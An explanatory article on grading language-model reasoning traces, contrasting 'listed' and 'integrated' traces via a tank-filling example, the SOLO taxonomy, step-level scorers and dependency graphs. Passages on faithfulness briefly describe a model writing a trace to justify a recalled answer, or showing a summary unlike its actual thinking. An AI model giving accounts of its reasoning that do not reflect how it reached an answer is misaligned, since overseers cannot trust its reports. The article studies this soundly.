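# Evaluating whether a model's reasoning connects its steps or only lists correct ones

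## What it means for reasoning steps to be integrated

Reasoning steps are integrated when later steps use and combine earlier ones until the answer follows. Language models usually write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. They have built many tools for grading traces, because a right answer is weak evidence of good reasoning. Many of these tools check each step for false statements or faulty arithmetic. A trace can pass that check and reach the right answer even if nothing in the text connects its steps into an argument.

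A school word problem shows the difference. An empty tank holds 240 litres. Pump A adds 12 litres a minute, pump B adds 8, and a leak drains 5. How long does the tank take to fill? One model might write this:

> Pump A alone would fill the tank in 20 minutes. Pump B alone would fill it in 30 minutes. The leak would empty a full tank in 48 minutes. So the answer is 16 minutes.

Another might write this:

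> Together the pumps add 20 litres a minute. The leak removes 5 of those, which leaves a net gain of 15. Dividing 240 by 15 gives 16, so the tank fills in 16 minutes.

Both traces end on 16, and every statement in both is true (the leak is meant to run at 5 litres a minute whatever the water level). The first is a listed trace. Its three opening sentences could go in any order, and a reader could delete one without affecting the other two. The last sentence begins with "so", but the inference that word signals is missing. The second is an integrated trace because the 15 depends on the 20, and the 16 depends on the 15.

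The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If the last number had been 17, a reader could spot the mistake in the integrated trace, since 240 divided by 15 is not 17. With the listed trace, the reader would have to solve the problem independently to notice. If the leak worsened to 8 litres a minute, a reader could follow the change through the integrated trace, where the net gain drops to 12 and the time rises to 20 minutes. In the listed trace, the time the leak alone takes to drain 240 litres would fall from 48 minutes to 30, but nothing in the text shows how that affects the 16.

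### The SOLO levels

Education researchers had terms for this difference long before anyone graded language models. In 1982, the Australian academics John Biggs and Kevin Collis published the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), a scale for judging how well the parts of a learner's answer fit together. They developed it by analysing the structure of answers that students had written. The lowest of its five levels is for answers that miss the point. Hattie and Brown describe the other four at length in a 2004 technical report for asTTle, a New Zealand project that built tests for schools. The tank problem can illustrate all five.

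| Level | What the answer contains | An answer to the tank problem |
|---|---|---|
| Prestructural | Nothing to the point | "Two pumps are better than one." |
| Unistructural | One relevant point | "Pump A adds 12 litres a minute, so 20 minutes." |
| Multistructural | Several relevant points, each on its own | The listed trace |
| Relational | Several points that form a coherent whole | The integrated trace |
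| Extended abstract | That whole, generalised beyond the case | "Divide the volume by inflow minus outflow. If the leak drains as fast as the pumps fill, the tank never fills." |

A learner moves from unistructural to multistructural by knowing more things. The move from multistructural to relational is a different kind of change, and the asTTle report draws its line between surface and deep thinking there. A multistructural answer links each of several pieces of information to the question, while a relational answer also links the pieces to one another through an underlying structure. The listed trace closely fits the multistructural description, because each of its three times bears on how long the tank takes to fill, but no sentence relates one time to another. A one-page guide to SOLO from Northwestern University compares multistructural answers to a shopping list.

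According to Biggs and Collis, to go beyond listing separate pieces, the learner has to find a principle that covers them all and turns them into "a coherent system wherein the parts are inter-related". Extra knowledge or a practised procedure is not enough. In the tank problem, the principle is that flows into and out of the same vessel add up, with outflow counting as negative. The integrated trace contains no general statement of this principle but applies it twice, once to combine the pumps' flows and once to subtract the leak.

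Hattie and Brown give a mathematical example in which the same step is easy to see. Pupils look at a row of houses made of matchsticks, where one house takes 5 sticks and two take 9. To find how many sticks three houses take, they only need to count (13). If they are told that 52 houses take 209 sticks and asked about 53, they must notice that each further house adds four sticks, whatever the number of houses, to reach 213. This reasoning is relational, and a rule for any number of houses, S = 4H + 1, is extended abstract.

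The example also helps separate complexity from difficulty, which the asTTle report counts among the main advantages of SOLO. Bigger numbers or additional steps make a question harder without making the thinking more relational. Likewise, if the tank had five more pumps, the listed trace would gain five more true sentences but would still be a list. So neither the length of a trace nor the number of correct steps in it indicates its level.

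Biggs and Collis made SOLO for students' answers, so applying it to a language model is an analogy. Its descriptions of the levels still apply, because they concern only the text of an answer, but some of the theory behind the levels does not. Biggs and Collis ordered them partly by how much working memory and attention each demands, and they thought that a learner's motives and prior knowledge shaped the result. There is no particular reason to expect a model to find relational answers harder than lists in the way a twelve-year-old does.

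In *Cognitive Development, Mathematics Learning, Information Processing and a Refocusing*, Collis distinguishes a pupil's "hypothetical cognitive structure", which limits what the pupil can do, from the structure of the learned outcome. The outcome depends on those limits and also on experience, opportunities to learn and motivation. A pupil who lists steps without connecting them may therefore be capable of more, and the same may be true of a model.

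Test designers can use SOLO to classify questions as well as answers. The tank problem is relational, because nobody can solve it from one flow alone. When a pupil answers such a question correctly in an exam, that is decent evidence of relational thinking. The listed trace also reaches the correct answer, but its text is multistructural, so the answer and the text suggest different levels.

SOLO research that involves AI can still assess students' answers. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questions a student in conversation and grades each response by whether it contains one isolated fact, several unconnected facts or logically integrated ones. The paper treats these differences as strictly observable, which seems optimistic. The "so" in the listed trace is enough to make a hurried grader see a connection, and a student who writes two related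 facts side by side may be relying on the reader to see the relation. Turning the levels into a rubric, a written guide to what earns each score, is a separate problem.

### Terms for grading a trace

Research on language models has its own vocabulary, which only partly overlaps with SOLO's. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) surveyed the tools that grade traces, found that researchers had been using inconsistent criteria, and sorted those criteria into four groups: factuality, validity, coherence and utility. They define a reasoning trace as the series of intermediate steps in natural language that a model generates before its final answer. A step is the smallest piece of the trace that a grader scores, usually a sentence or a single claim, and the listed trace has four steps.

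That unit works well for short traces but less well for the long ones that newer models write, which contain hesitation, backtracking and self-correction. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing measures tend to give low scores to both a wrong step and its later correction, although together they may be sound reasoning.

Factuality is whether a step agrees with reliable sources or, in the narrow sense, with the material in the question. If a document gives Einstein's birth year as 1879, a step that gives it as 1789 is not factual. In the tank problem, factual reasoning uses 240, 12, 8 and 5 as its only starting values.

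A step is valid if it contains no logical error, but researchers apply this definition in different ways. Some require that the earlier steps entail the step, meaning that it must be true if they are. Others require only that it not contradict them. In mathematics, the usual test is whether the calculation is right. The opening steps of the listed trace are valid by all three standards, because 240/12 = 20, 240/8 = 30 and 240/5 = 48.

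A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it depends on. The survey's example of an incoherent step is "Next, we add 42 to 16" when no earlier step explains where the 42 came from. Shuffling the steps of a good trace is an easy way to make it incoherent. Each step may still follow from the question, and so remain valid, but some steps will appear before the results they rely on.

Coherence is the closest of the four criteria to integration, but a trace can be coherent without being integrated. The first three steps of the listed trace rely only on the question, so no earlier step could have left out something they need, and they are coherent in any order. In general, the less the steps of a trace depend on one another, the fewer ways it can be incoherent.

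Only the last step of the listed trace is open to dispute. One grader could say that the step has what it needs because all three times are listed. Another could say that the 16 appears without explanation, much like the 42. The survey does not settle this. Lee and Hockenmaier call coherence inherently subjective compared with the other criteria, and note that there is no consensus on how much a trace may leave out. In one collection of science explanations, one team of annotators judged the sentence "A part of something is present in that something" to be a necessary step, and another team judged it unnecessary.

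Utility is whether a step helps to reach the correct answer. A narrow version compares the step with a known solution. In the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful if it belongs to a solution such as 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24. A broader version estimates the chance of ending up at the right answer from a given point, often by letting the model continue many times and counting how often it succeeds. A third approach measures how much the trace raises a model's probability of producing the correct answer:

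log p(answer | trace) − log p(answer | no trace)

None of these specifically measures integration. The three times in the listed trace could score well on the last measure, since a model that reads 20, 30 and 48 may be able to do the remaining arithmetic without help. The trace would then score well even though the model combined the times itself after reading them.

The survey's four criteria all concern the written trace, whereas faithfulness concerns how the trace relates to the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. They distinguish this from validity, which requires the steps of a whole trace to be correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A trace can therefore be valid without being faithful, or be invalid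 because it faithfully records a mistake the model made. The literature also uses "faithfulness" for the agreement between a trace's claims and the evidence supplied with the question, which is much closer to factuality.

### Four questions about a trace

For judging integration, these terms boil down to four questions:

1. Support: do the given facts and the earlier steps support each step?
2. Sufficiency: do the steps jointly suffice for the answer?
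3. Combination: does the text itself combine the steps?
4. Use: did the model use that combination to reach its answer?

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) defines the first two exactly. Its term for support is local soundness. A grader scores each substantive step 1 if the evidence and the preceding steps support it and 0 if they do not, then multiplies the scores, so a single unsupported step gives the whole trace a 0. The three times in the listed trace each score 1, so the trace also scores 1.

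Sufficiency in this scheme has two parts, alignment and closure, and a trace needs both. Alignment means that the trace works toward what the question asks for. Closure means that the claims in the trace, taken as premises, establish the answer the model submitted. (In SOLO, "closure" means a learner's wish to reach a conclusion and be done.)

The listed trace is aligned, because it is about filling times throughout. It also has closure. If pump A fills the tank in 20 minutes, it fills 1/20 of the tank each minute. Pump B fills 1/30, and the leak removes 1/48. Then

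1/20 + 1/30 − 1/48 = 12/240 + 8/240 − 5/240 = 15/240 = 1/16

and the tank gains a sixteenth of its volume every minute, which means it fills in 16. The three times are enough to fix the answer even for someone who has forgotten that the tank holds 240 litres. So the listed trace passes on support and on sufficiency. It fails on combination, because the line of fractions above appears nowhere in it.

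If closure means only that the premises imply the answer, then a trace that copied out the four numbers in the question and wrote "16" underneath would have closure too. A strict grader might find this too generous and prefer to fail both that trace and the listed one on sufficiency. The definition in Chu and colleagues does not say how long an inference the reader may have to supply. This matters little in the problems they studied, where a model combines a few facts from supplied passages and the last inference is often as short as comparing two dates, but it can matter a great deal in arithmetic. It is cleaner to read sufficiency as plain implication, however much work the implication takes, and to judge whether the trace does that work under the question about combination. Otherwise a failing score would not show whether the trace lacks a fact or has all its facts and never combines them.

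*Semantic Chains* (2026), a set of rules for linking facts from a question to its answer, likewise checks separately whether the chain is connected and whether it suffices for the answer. Two neighbouring facts must verifiably refer to the same object and must also be structurally related in the source material. A shared word does not establish that relation. By the same reasoning, repeated mentions of the tank and its minutes would not connect the sentences in the listed trace. A connected chain is still weaker than an integrated trace, because the chains in *Semantic Chains* link one fact to the next, whereas the tank problem requires combining three flows into one number.

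Small changes to the tank traces show that a trace can meet some of the criteria of support, sufficiency and combination without meeting all three. Suppose a model misreads pump B's rate as 9 litres a minute and writes that the pumps add 21, the leak leaves 16, and 240/16 is 15. This trace fails on support because the 9 isn't in the question, but its claims do establish its answer of 15, and it combines them properly. Suppose another model writes that the pumps add 20 litres a minute, that without a leak they would fill the tank in 12 minutes, and that the answer is 16. Every step before the answer is true, and the trace combines the two pumps' rates. It fails on sufficiency because the leak's rate is missing and nothing in the trace leads to 16.

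Reading the trace can answer the other questions, but not the question about use. A model could have met the tank problem in its training data, recalled the 16, and then written the integrated trace to justify it. The text would be identical to that of a model that had worked the problem out. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing for use by changing a step that ought to affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

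The listed trace leaves even more room for doubt. The model may have added the fractions internally without writing that step down, remembered the answer, or guessed it. If it added them internally, it integrated the steps even though the trace doesn't show it, much like Collis's pupil, whose answer falls short of what the pupil can do. A low mark for combination is therefore a judgement about the text, not the model's ability.

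## How a trace can be right at every step and still fail

Most tools for grading reasoning traces mark each step separately, then combine the marks into one score. This works well for finding false steps, but a trace with no false steps can still address the wrong question or end with an answer that its own steps rule out.

### Scoring one step at a time

Researchers began scoring steps because a model can reach a right answer through bad steps. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students check solutions that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote for 146 competition problems. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but the students judged only 39.7% of the solutions sound. On 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models found 13 correct answers, none by sound reasoning.

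A step scorer splits the trace, usually at line breaks or the ends of sentences. It labels each step in the light of the question and the steps before it, then combines the labels. Guo and colleagues use labels of 1 and 0 and multiply them, so a single 0 fails the whole solution. Other scorers give each step a probability of being correct, and two rules for combining these are common:

product: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

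minimum: the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

The rules for combining step scores differ mainly in how they treat length. Ten steps at 0.95 each have a product of about 0.60 but a minimum of 0.95. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the minimum. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that adding up the labels would be a mistake where one error invalidates the entire chain, because a model could earn a high score for many correct steps around a fatal one.

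Some verifiers give no combined score. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), a model returns the position of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if all the steps are correct. This format has no way to report that a solution fails as a whole when every step is correct.

Reordering the step scores also leaves their product and minimum unchanged. A missing connection can therefore lower the overall score only if it lowers the label of some step, so what the labels mean matters a great deal.

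### What three early sets of labels could detect

In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to math problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is right. Nwadike and colleagues still cited PRM800K in 2026 as a resource for measuring whether steps are valid.

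Labellers gave each step +1, 0 or −1. A step got 0 if it was correct and reasonable in context and contained only easily verified computations. It got +1 if it also made progress towards the solution. Any other step got −1, and for most of the data the labellers stopped at the first −1.

Under PRM800K's rules, the three filling and emptying times in the listed tank trace would each earn +1 or 0, depending on whether the labeller saw them as progress. The last sentence, "So the answer is 16 minutes", is harder to label because the computation behind it is missing and takes some work to reconstruct. A strict labeller could give it −1 for that reason, but a lenient one could give it +1 because labellers could see the correct final answer, which is also 16. A labeller could therefore penalise a trace that merely lists correct steps, but only at its last step.

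A reward model trained on these labels would have had few chances to learn to do the same. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, because the researchers mostly chose to label convincing solutions with wrong answers.

Progress was the part of the labeling scheme closest to integration, but the final score left it out. Lightman and colleagues had their model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the reward model picked the solution with the highest score. When they counted a 0 as positive and multiplied the step scores, 78.2% of the chosen answers were correct. Other ways of treating 0s and combining step scores gave between 77.4% and 77.8%, so they kept the first method. But the test counted only final answers, so a scorer would have gained nothing by preferring an integrated solution to a list of steps that ended in the same answer.

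Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, replaced human labels with automatic measures. Their method, ReCEval, splits each step into claims, typically some premises and a conclusion. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, then gives the probability that the premises imply the conclusion. This is correctness within a step. Correctness given earlier steps is weaker, because it requires only that the conclusion not contradict anything in the question or in previous conclusions:

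1 − (highest probability of a contradiction)

The remaining measure, informativeness, is a version of what Lee and Hockenmaier call utility. It is the amount by which step i makes the model's answer easier to predict:

log p(answer | steps 1 to i) − log p(answer | steps 1 to i − 1)

On each measure, the trace as a whole gets the score of its worst step.

Checking correctness within a step can expose a missing link. When one model was asked what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth, it wrote that gravity causes orbits, "so gravity causes moon to orbit earth". The final answer, Earth's gravity, is right, but the step never establishes that the Moon orbits Earth. ReCEval can detect this gap because the step contains both the premise and the conclusion. In the listed tank trace, each sentence contains only one claim, so there is no premise to test the conclusion against.

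The other two measures would not help much. An answer of 16 minutes contradicts none of the three times, and 17 would probably pass as well, because the contradiction appears only once someone adds the fractions. All three times could also count as informative, since a predictor can combine them even though the trace does not.

ReCEval's informativeness score had a correlation of 0.67 with the presence of irrelevant sentences planted in human-written chains, against 0.54 for the best earlier tool. On model-written solutions to school mathematics problems, its best correlation with human ratings of coherence was only 0.31. Informativeness also penalises some good reasoning, since 27.3% of the human-written chains contained at least one step that brought no gain.

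*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset that again uses human labels. It contains 3,360 steps from 1,002 answers that three models gave to questions requiring general knowledge. Annotators marked whether each step was relevant and whether it introduced an outside fact, drew an inference or did both. They checked facts against Wikipedia paragraphs (the attribution label) and inferences against the question and the earlier steps (the logic label). An answer passes if every step is correct, and irrelevant steps do not count against it.

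When judging logic, the annotators assumed the stated facts were true. One chain gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is correct. Judging facts and logic separately is useful because a false fact and a bad inference need different corrections.

The logic label comes closer than anything in ReCEval to testing whether a trace combines its steps, but the listed trace still meets its definition. A logic step is correct if it *can* be inferred from the previous steps, and 16 can be inferred from 20, 30 and 48. An annotator looking for missing reasoning might still object to the last sentence, but automatic verifiers were less likely to object. The language models that Jacovi and colleagues prompted tended to accept inferences, and their F1 scores on incorrect ones, which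 combine precision and recall, were only about 33 to 47 out of 100. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Whether step scoring catches a list thus depends largely on how it treats a step that is true but unjustified. Guo and colleagues count logical gaps, unjustified conclusions and "solution by guess" as errors, so they would probably fail the listed trace. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions for testing verifiers, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM*'s own labels mark the first unjustified step. The paper suggests that this difference explains most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly.

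Even the strict convention works only if the answer is one of the scored steps. If the answer is on its own line and the scorer grades only what comes before it, the scorer will find no bad step in the listed trace.

### Correct arithmetic on the wrong plan

Some checkers test little more than whether the arithmetic in a trace is correct, so they can miss other kinds of failure. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) studied LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on 1,319 school word problems. Every equation was true in 67.1% of the model's wrong traces.

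In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. The model wrote that 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Each calculation is correct, but the problem gives no reason to multiply the eggs laid by the eggs eaten.

Hegde's detector checked the equations, and also that the trace used the numbers in the question, that each value had a source and that the trace ended with the quantity asked for. It did not flag the egg trace. Across the test set, it flagged 18.3% of the correct traces but only 12% of the traces that carried out a wrong plan correctly.

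The egg trace is the reverse of the listed tank trace. Its steps are connected, because each one after the first uses the result before it, but its answer is wrong. Whether it is "right at every step" depends on how a grader reads the first equation, 16 × 3 = 48. The equation is true as arithmetic, but nothing in the question supports it as a step in working out how many eggs are left to sell. A human labeller following PRM800K's rules would have good reason to give it −1.

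### The local-global gap

Better step labels would catch the egg trace, but they would not catch every failure. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu and colleagues measured what remains when each step has real support from the evidence. A step is substantive if removing it would take away a claim, an inference, a computation or something similar. Local soundness, L, multiplies the support scores (ℓ, each 1 or 0) of these steps:

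L = ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓₙ

Alignment (A, whether the trace pursues the question) and closure (C, whether its claims establish the submitted answer) are also 1 or 0, and global sufficiency requires both:

G = A × C

A response falls into the local-global gap when L = 1 and AC = 0.

The paper's main example is a question about which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was born before Holofcener. Then it answered *Please Give*. All five steps are supported, so L = 1, and they address the question, so A = 1. But they lead to *Moonstruck*, not the answer the model gave, so C = 0. More evidence would not have helped, because the steps already established the correct answer.

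The same thing happens in logic puzzles. *SymStep* (2026) describes a trace that derives that Adam is the engineer but lists him as the teacher in its final answer. *VeryTrace* (2026) adds a separate check for such cases, close to a test of closure, in which a language model assumes all earlier claims are valid and judges whether the conclusion follows from them.

Chu and colleagues sort the gap into three types. In path deviation, the trace is not aligned (A = 0), as when it works out which of the two films came out first. A trace that is aligned but not closed shows answer decoupling if its claims would establish the *correct* answer, as in the film example, and incomplete reasoning if they would not. A trace that gave Jewison's year of birth but not Holofcener's, and then answered *Moonstruck*, would be incomplete even though the answer is right.

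### How often it happens

The study used questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several passages among distracting ones. Two screeners and an adjudicator reviewed 1,300 questions and kept the 866 whose passages supported exactly one answer that matched the reference answer, so missing evidence could not explain a failure. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B each answered every question once, giving 2,598 responses.

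Two annotators from a pool of six judged each response. They assessed the steps and alignment before seeing the submitted answer, and closure before seeing the reference answer. They agreed on at least 95% of the yes-or-no judgements of each kind, and another annotator settled disagreements.

The definitions also provide a check on the labels. If the evidence allows only one answer, every step has support, and the trace is on target and establishes its answer, then the answer must be correct. Six responses had labels that broke this rule, and the adjudicator reviewed them.

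In the final labels, 1,914 responses (73.7%) passed all three criteria. Of the rest, 313 failed on global sufficiency, and 145 of those (46.3%) were sound at every step. These were 69 cases of answer decoupling (47.6%), 51 of path deviation (35.2%) and 25 of incomplete reasoning (17.2%). Every combination of model and question set produced at least one of the 145.

The gap makes up only 5.6% of all responses, but it accounts for 132 of the models' 484 wrong answers (27.3%). A perfect checker of individual steps would have passed all 132 of these responses.

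The opposite mismatch was more common. In 371 responses, the trace was on target and established its answer, but at least one step lacked support. Sufficiency also differs from correctness. Of the wrong answers, 199 followed from traces that were sufficient but relied on unsupported claims, while 28 correct answers had traces that were not sufficient.

All three models are small, and the two Qwen models ran with thinking mode off, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often the strongest current models fail in this way. They do show that ordinary model output can have local soundness without global sufficiency, or the reverse, so measuring one is no substitute for measuring the other.

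### What the detectors caught

Chu and colleagues then tested five automatic detectors on the same responses. Three of them check claims against the evidence. RAGAS and VeriScore split the whole response, including the answer, into statements and report the share that the evidence supports. AlignScore rates how well the evidence supports each step but does not rate the answer.

The other two are not given the evidence. The alignment judge is a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, that reads the question and the trace and decides whether the trace pursues the right target. The closure detector is an entailment model that takes the trace as its premise and tests whether the submitted answer follows from it.

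To make the detectors comparable, the researchers set each one to flag at most 5% of the 1,914 reliable responses. The table gives the percentage of each kind of failure that the detectors then caught.

| Failure | Cases | RAGAS | VeriScore | AlignScore | Alignment judge | Closure detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path deviation | 51 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 3.9 | 66.7 | 13.7 |
| Answer decoupling | 69 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 17.4 | 56.5 |
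| Incomplete reasoning | 25 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| All gap cases | 145 | 11.0 | 9.7 | 6.2 | 42.1 | 42.8 |
| At least one unsupported step | 539 | 40.8 | 39.5 | 10.9 | 51.8 | 13.7 |

The evidence checkers caught at most 11.0% of the gap cases, probably largely because of how they compute their scores. In the film example, five supported steps and one wrong answer would give a supported share of about five-sixths, not far below the score of a typical good response. On RAGAS, reliable responses averaged 0.918 and gap cases 0.830. AlignScore is not given the answer, so it cannot detect that an answer contradicts the trace. It did no better than chance at telling gap cases from reliable responses.

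The alignment judge and the closure detector each caught about 42% of the gap cases, mostly different ones. The alignment judge was best at path deviation and the closure detector was far better at answer decoupling, which supports testing the two links separately. With thresholds set on some questions and tested on others, both detectors still caught 42.8%.

The alignment judge and the closure detector also each missed more than half of the gap cases, and neither tests only what its name suggests. The alignment judge flagged 51.8% of the responses with an unsupported step, although it is not meant to judge support. The closure detector may pick up some failures of alignment, because the statement it tests includes the question. Of the verifiers Jacovi and colleagues tried on REVEAL, the detector's entailment model was the best at matching facts to sources but the worst at judging logical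 steps, so a stronger model might find more failures of closure.

### Why a list can still pass

Chu and colleagues told their annotators fairly explicitly that a trace can pass without combining its claims. Such a trace can still count as aligned. It can also count as closed despite omitting an inference, as long as its claims directly imply the result. It is not closed if a premise is missing or if its claims allow another answer.

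The film example becomes a list if we delete the sentence that compares the directors' ages and correct the answer to *Moonstruck*. Four separate facts remain, all supported and relevant, and the two years of birth are enough to answer the question. So L = A = C = 1, and the response counts as reliable although its text never compares the years. Some of the study's 1,914 reliable responses may be lists like this, but their number is unknown because the annotators had no label for them.

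The listed tank trace passes in the same way, because its three times together imply 16. The rule for deciding whether a trace establishes the *reference* answer allows any unstated inference that follows from the claims, so the trace establishes 16 as the reference answer. A strict annotator might object that adding and subtracting three fractions is too long an inference for the submitted answer to count as "directly" implied. But the submitted answer is also 16, so it would be odd to say the claims establish one and not the other.

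The automatic closure detector might reject the list anyway. An entailment model that cannot add the fractions cannot infer the 16-minute answer from the list, but the integrated trace states that the tank fills in 16 minutes. A weak detector could therefore separate the two traces better than a strong one. It would be a poor basis for a test of combination, because the result would change once the detector could add the fractions.

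If the listed tank trace had ended on 17, it would have failed on closure, and the study's rules would have classed it as answer decoupling, like the film example. But the film trace makes the comparison that decides the question and then gives the wrong answer, while the tank trace never combines its times. Both would get the same label because the label depends on what the claims imply. The difference is visible only in the links between the steps.

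## Turning a trace into a graph of which step depends on which

In a dependency graph, each step of a trace is a node, and an arrow runs from each step to every later step that uses it. The facts in the question can be nodes too. The table lists the arrows for the two tank traces.

| Integrated trace | Listed trace |
|---|---|
| 12 and 8 → 20 litres a minute | 240 and 12 → 20 minutes |
| 20 and 5 → net gain of 15 | 240 and 8 → 30 minutes |
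| 15 and 240 → 16 minutes | 240 and 5 → 48 minutes |
| | ? → 16 minutes |

In the integrated trace, the arrows lead from the pumps' rates through the 20 and the 15 to the answer. In the listed trace, no arrow joins one time to another. Researchers don't all define an arrow the same way, and the definition determines whether any arrows lead from the three times to the 16.

Researchers build a dependency graph by choosing a text, splitting it into steps, labeling what each step does, and finding which earlier steps it uses.

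### Choosing the text and splitting it

Models trained to reason at length produce a long thinking trace and then a shorter final solution. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the final responses as typically concise and the thinking traces as structurally more complex. Either text can connect its steps when the other does not. A model could add up the tank's flows in its thinking and then give the user only the list, or collect unconnected results first and connect them in the final solution.

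Companies usually withhold the raw thinking traces of closed models and show a summary at most. A graph built from a summary leaves out any links lost in summarising and may include some that were added. Much of the research on dependency graphs therefore uses open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

*TRACES* (2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a step. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most split traces at every blank line, which can cut a derivation or a piece of code in half. The result also depends on how a model lays out its text. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) split at blank lines and excluded traces with fewer than two recognisable steps, which removed no traces from some models but 14% of a Mistral model's traces on school maths problems. Each tank trace is a single paragraph, so splitting at blank lines would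 turn it into one node with no arrows.

Splitting a trace by sentence is more precise than splitting it by paragraph but gives annotators more work. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared the two methods on 100 traces. It found that 89.0% of sentences contained a single kind of mental process, compared with 73.2% of paragraphs, but splitting by sentence raised the average number of pieces per trace from 112 to 182.

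A single sentence can contain two steps, so *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence when its clauses serve different purposes. It would split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" before "but", because the first part is a calculation and the second is a plan to check it.

Pieces that are too large can hide a list, and they hide integration because the model combines steps inside a single node, where no arrow can show it. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at words such as "Therefore" and "However", then merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. That suits the long traces in the paper, but every sentence in both tank traces is shorter than 100 characters, so the three separate times could end up in one node.

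### Labelling what each step does

Long traces contain plans, doubts and checks as well as inferences. ReasoningFlow, an annotation scheme by Lee and colleagues, has eight types of node. The three main types are reasoning, planning and reflection (a comment on an earlier step). The other five are facts recalled from memory, restatements, assumptions, examples and conclusions. A separate label, context, marks the text of the question.

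The scheme also has 14 types of arrow in four groups.

| Group | Types of arrow | What they link |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | A premise, plan or fact to the step that draws on it |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | A step to the plan that it prompts |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | A step to a comment on it |
| Validate | support, attack | A claim to a later one that confirms or contradicts it |

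The labels matter because many arrows don't show results being combined. In traces that argue for a position on a public question, Lee and colleagues often found "proceed" arrows from one plan to the next, where the model introduced one sub-argument after another. Such a trace may still be a list, even though it has many arrows. In the integrated tank trace, by contrast, all the arrows in the table would be "infer" arrows.

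*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) uses three types of arrow. A later step may require the earlier one, benefit from it without requiring it, or merely repeat it. Only the required steps are good evidence of integration.

### Finding each step's premises

The most direct way to find the arrows is to ask a language model which earlier steps a given step needs. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call these steps its premises. A set of premises P for a step s must meet two conditions, where F is 1 if a checker could verify the step from what it has and 0 if not:

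F(s | P) = 1

F(s | P without any one of its members) = 0

A step's premises must be enough to check the step, and each one must be necessary. A premise-augmented chain is the original trace with each step's premises attached.

Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of finding premises. In one, the model sees the whole trace up to a step and names all of that step's premises at once. In the other, it judges each pair of steps separately. On correct solutions to school maths problems, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 91.5 with the first method and 85.6 with the second. Judging pairs led models to mark indirect premises as direct ones. In the integrated tank trace, this mistake would add a needless arrow from the 20 to the 16.

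Judging pairs also takes more work, because a trace with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. QwQ-32B's traces for competition maths problems averaged 456 steps in ReasoningFlow, or about 104,000 pairs. Banfi and colleagues nevertheless judge every pair, using a small model. Zhang and colleagues show the model only some of the earlier steps, mainly those on the current line of reasoning and the ends of other branches. They consider this sufficient in practice, but it will miss a link to a result in the middle of an abandoned branch.

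Knowing the premises helps locate errors. Mukherjee and colleagues first check the calculations in each step on their own, then whether the step follows from its premises and the question. Finally, they follow the arrows to find accumulation errors, which are valid steps that rest on a wrong premise. In the earlier example, where pump B's rate is misread as 9, the total of 21 litres a minute is the original error, and the 16 and the 15 that follow from it are accumulation errors.

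The researchers tested this on 607 solutions by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, some of which contained planted errors. The table shows how often a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, classified steps correctly in the school maths solutions that reached a wrong answer without a planted error.

| Kind of step | With the whole trace so far | With only the premises it found |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% |
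| Original error | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% |

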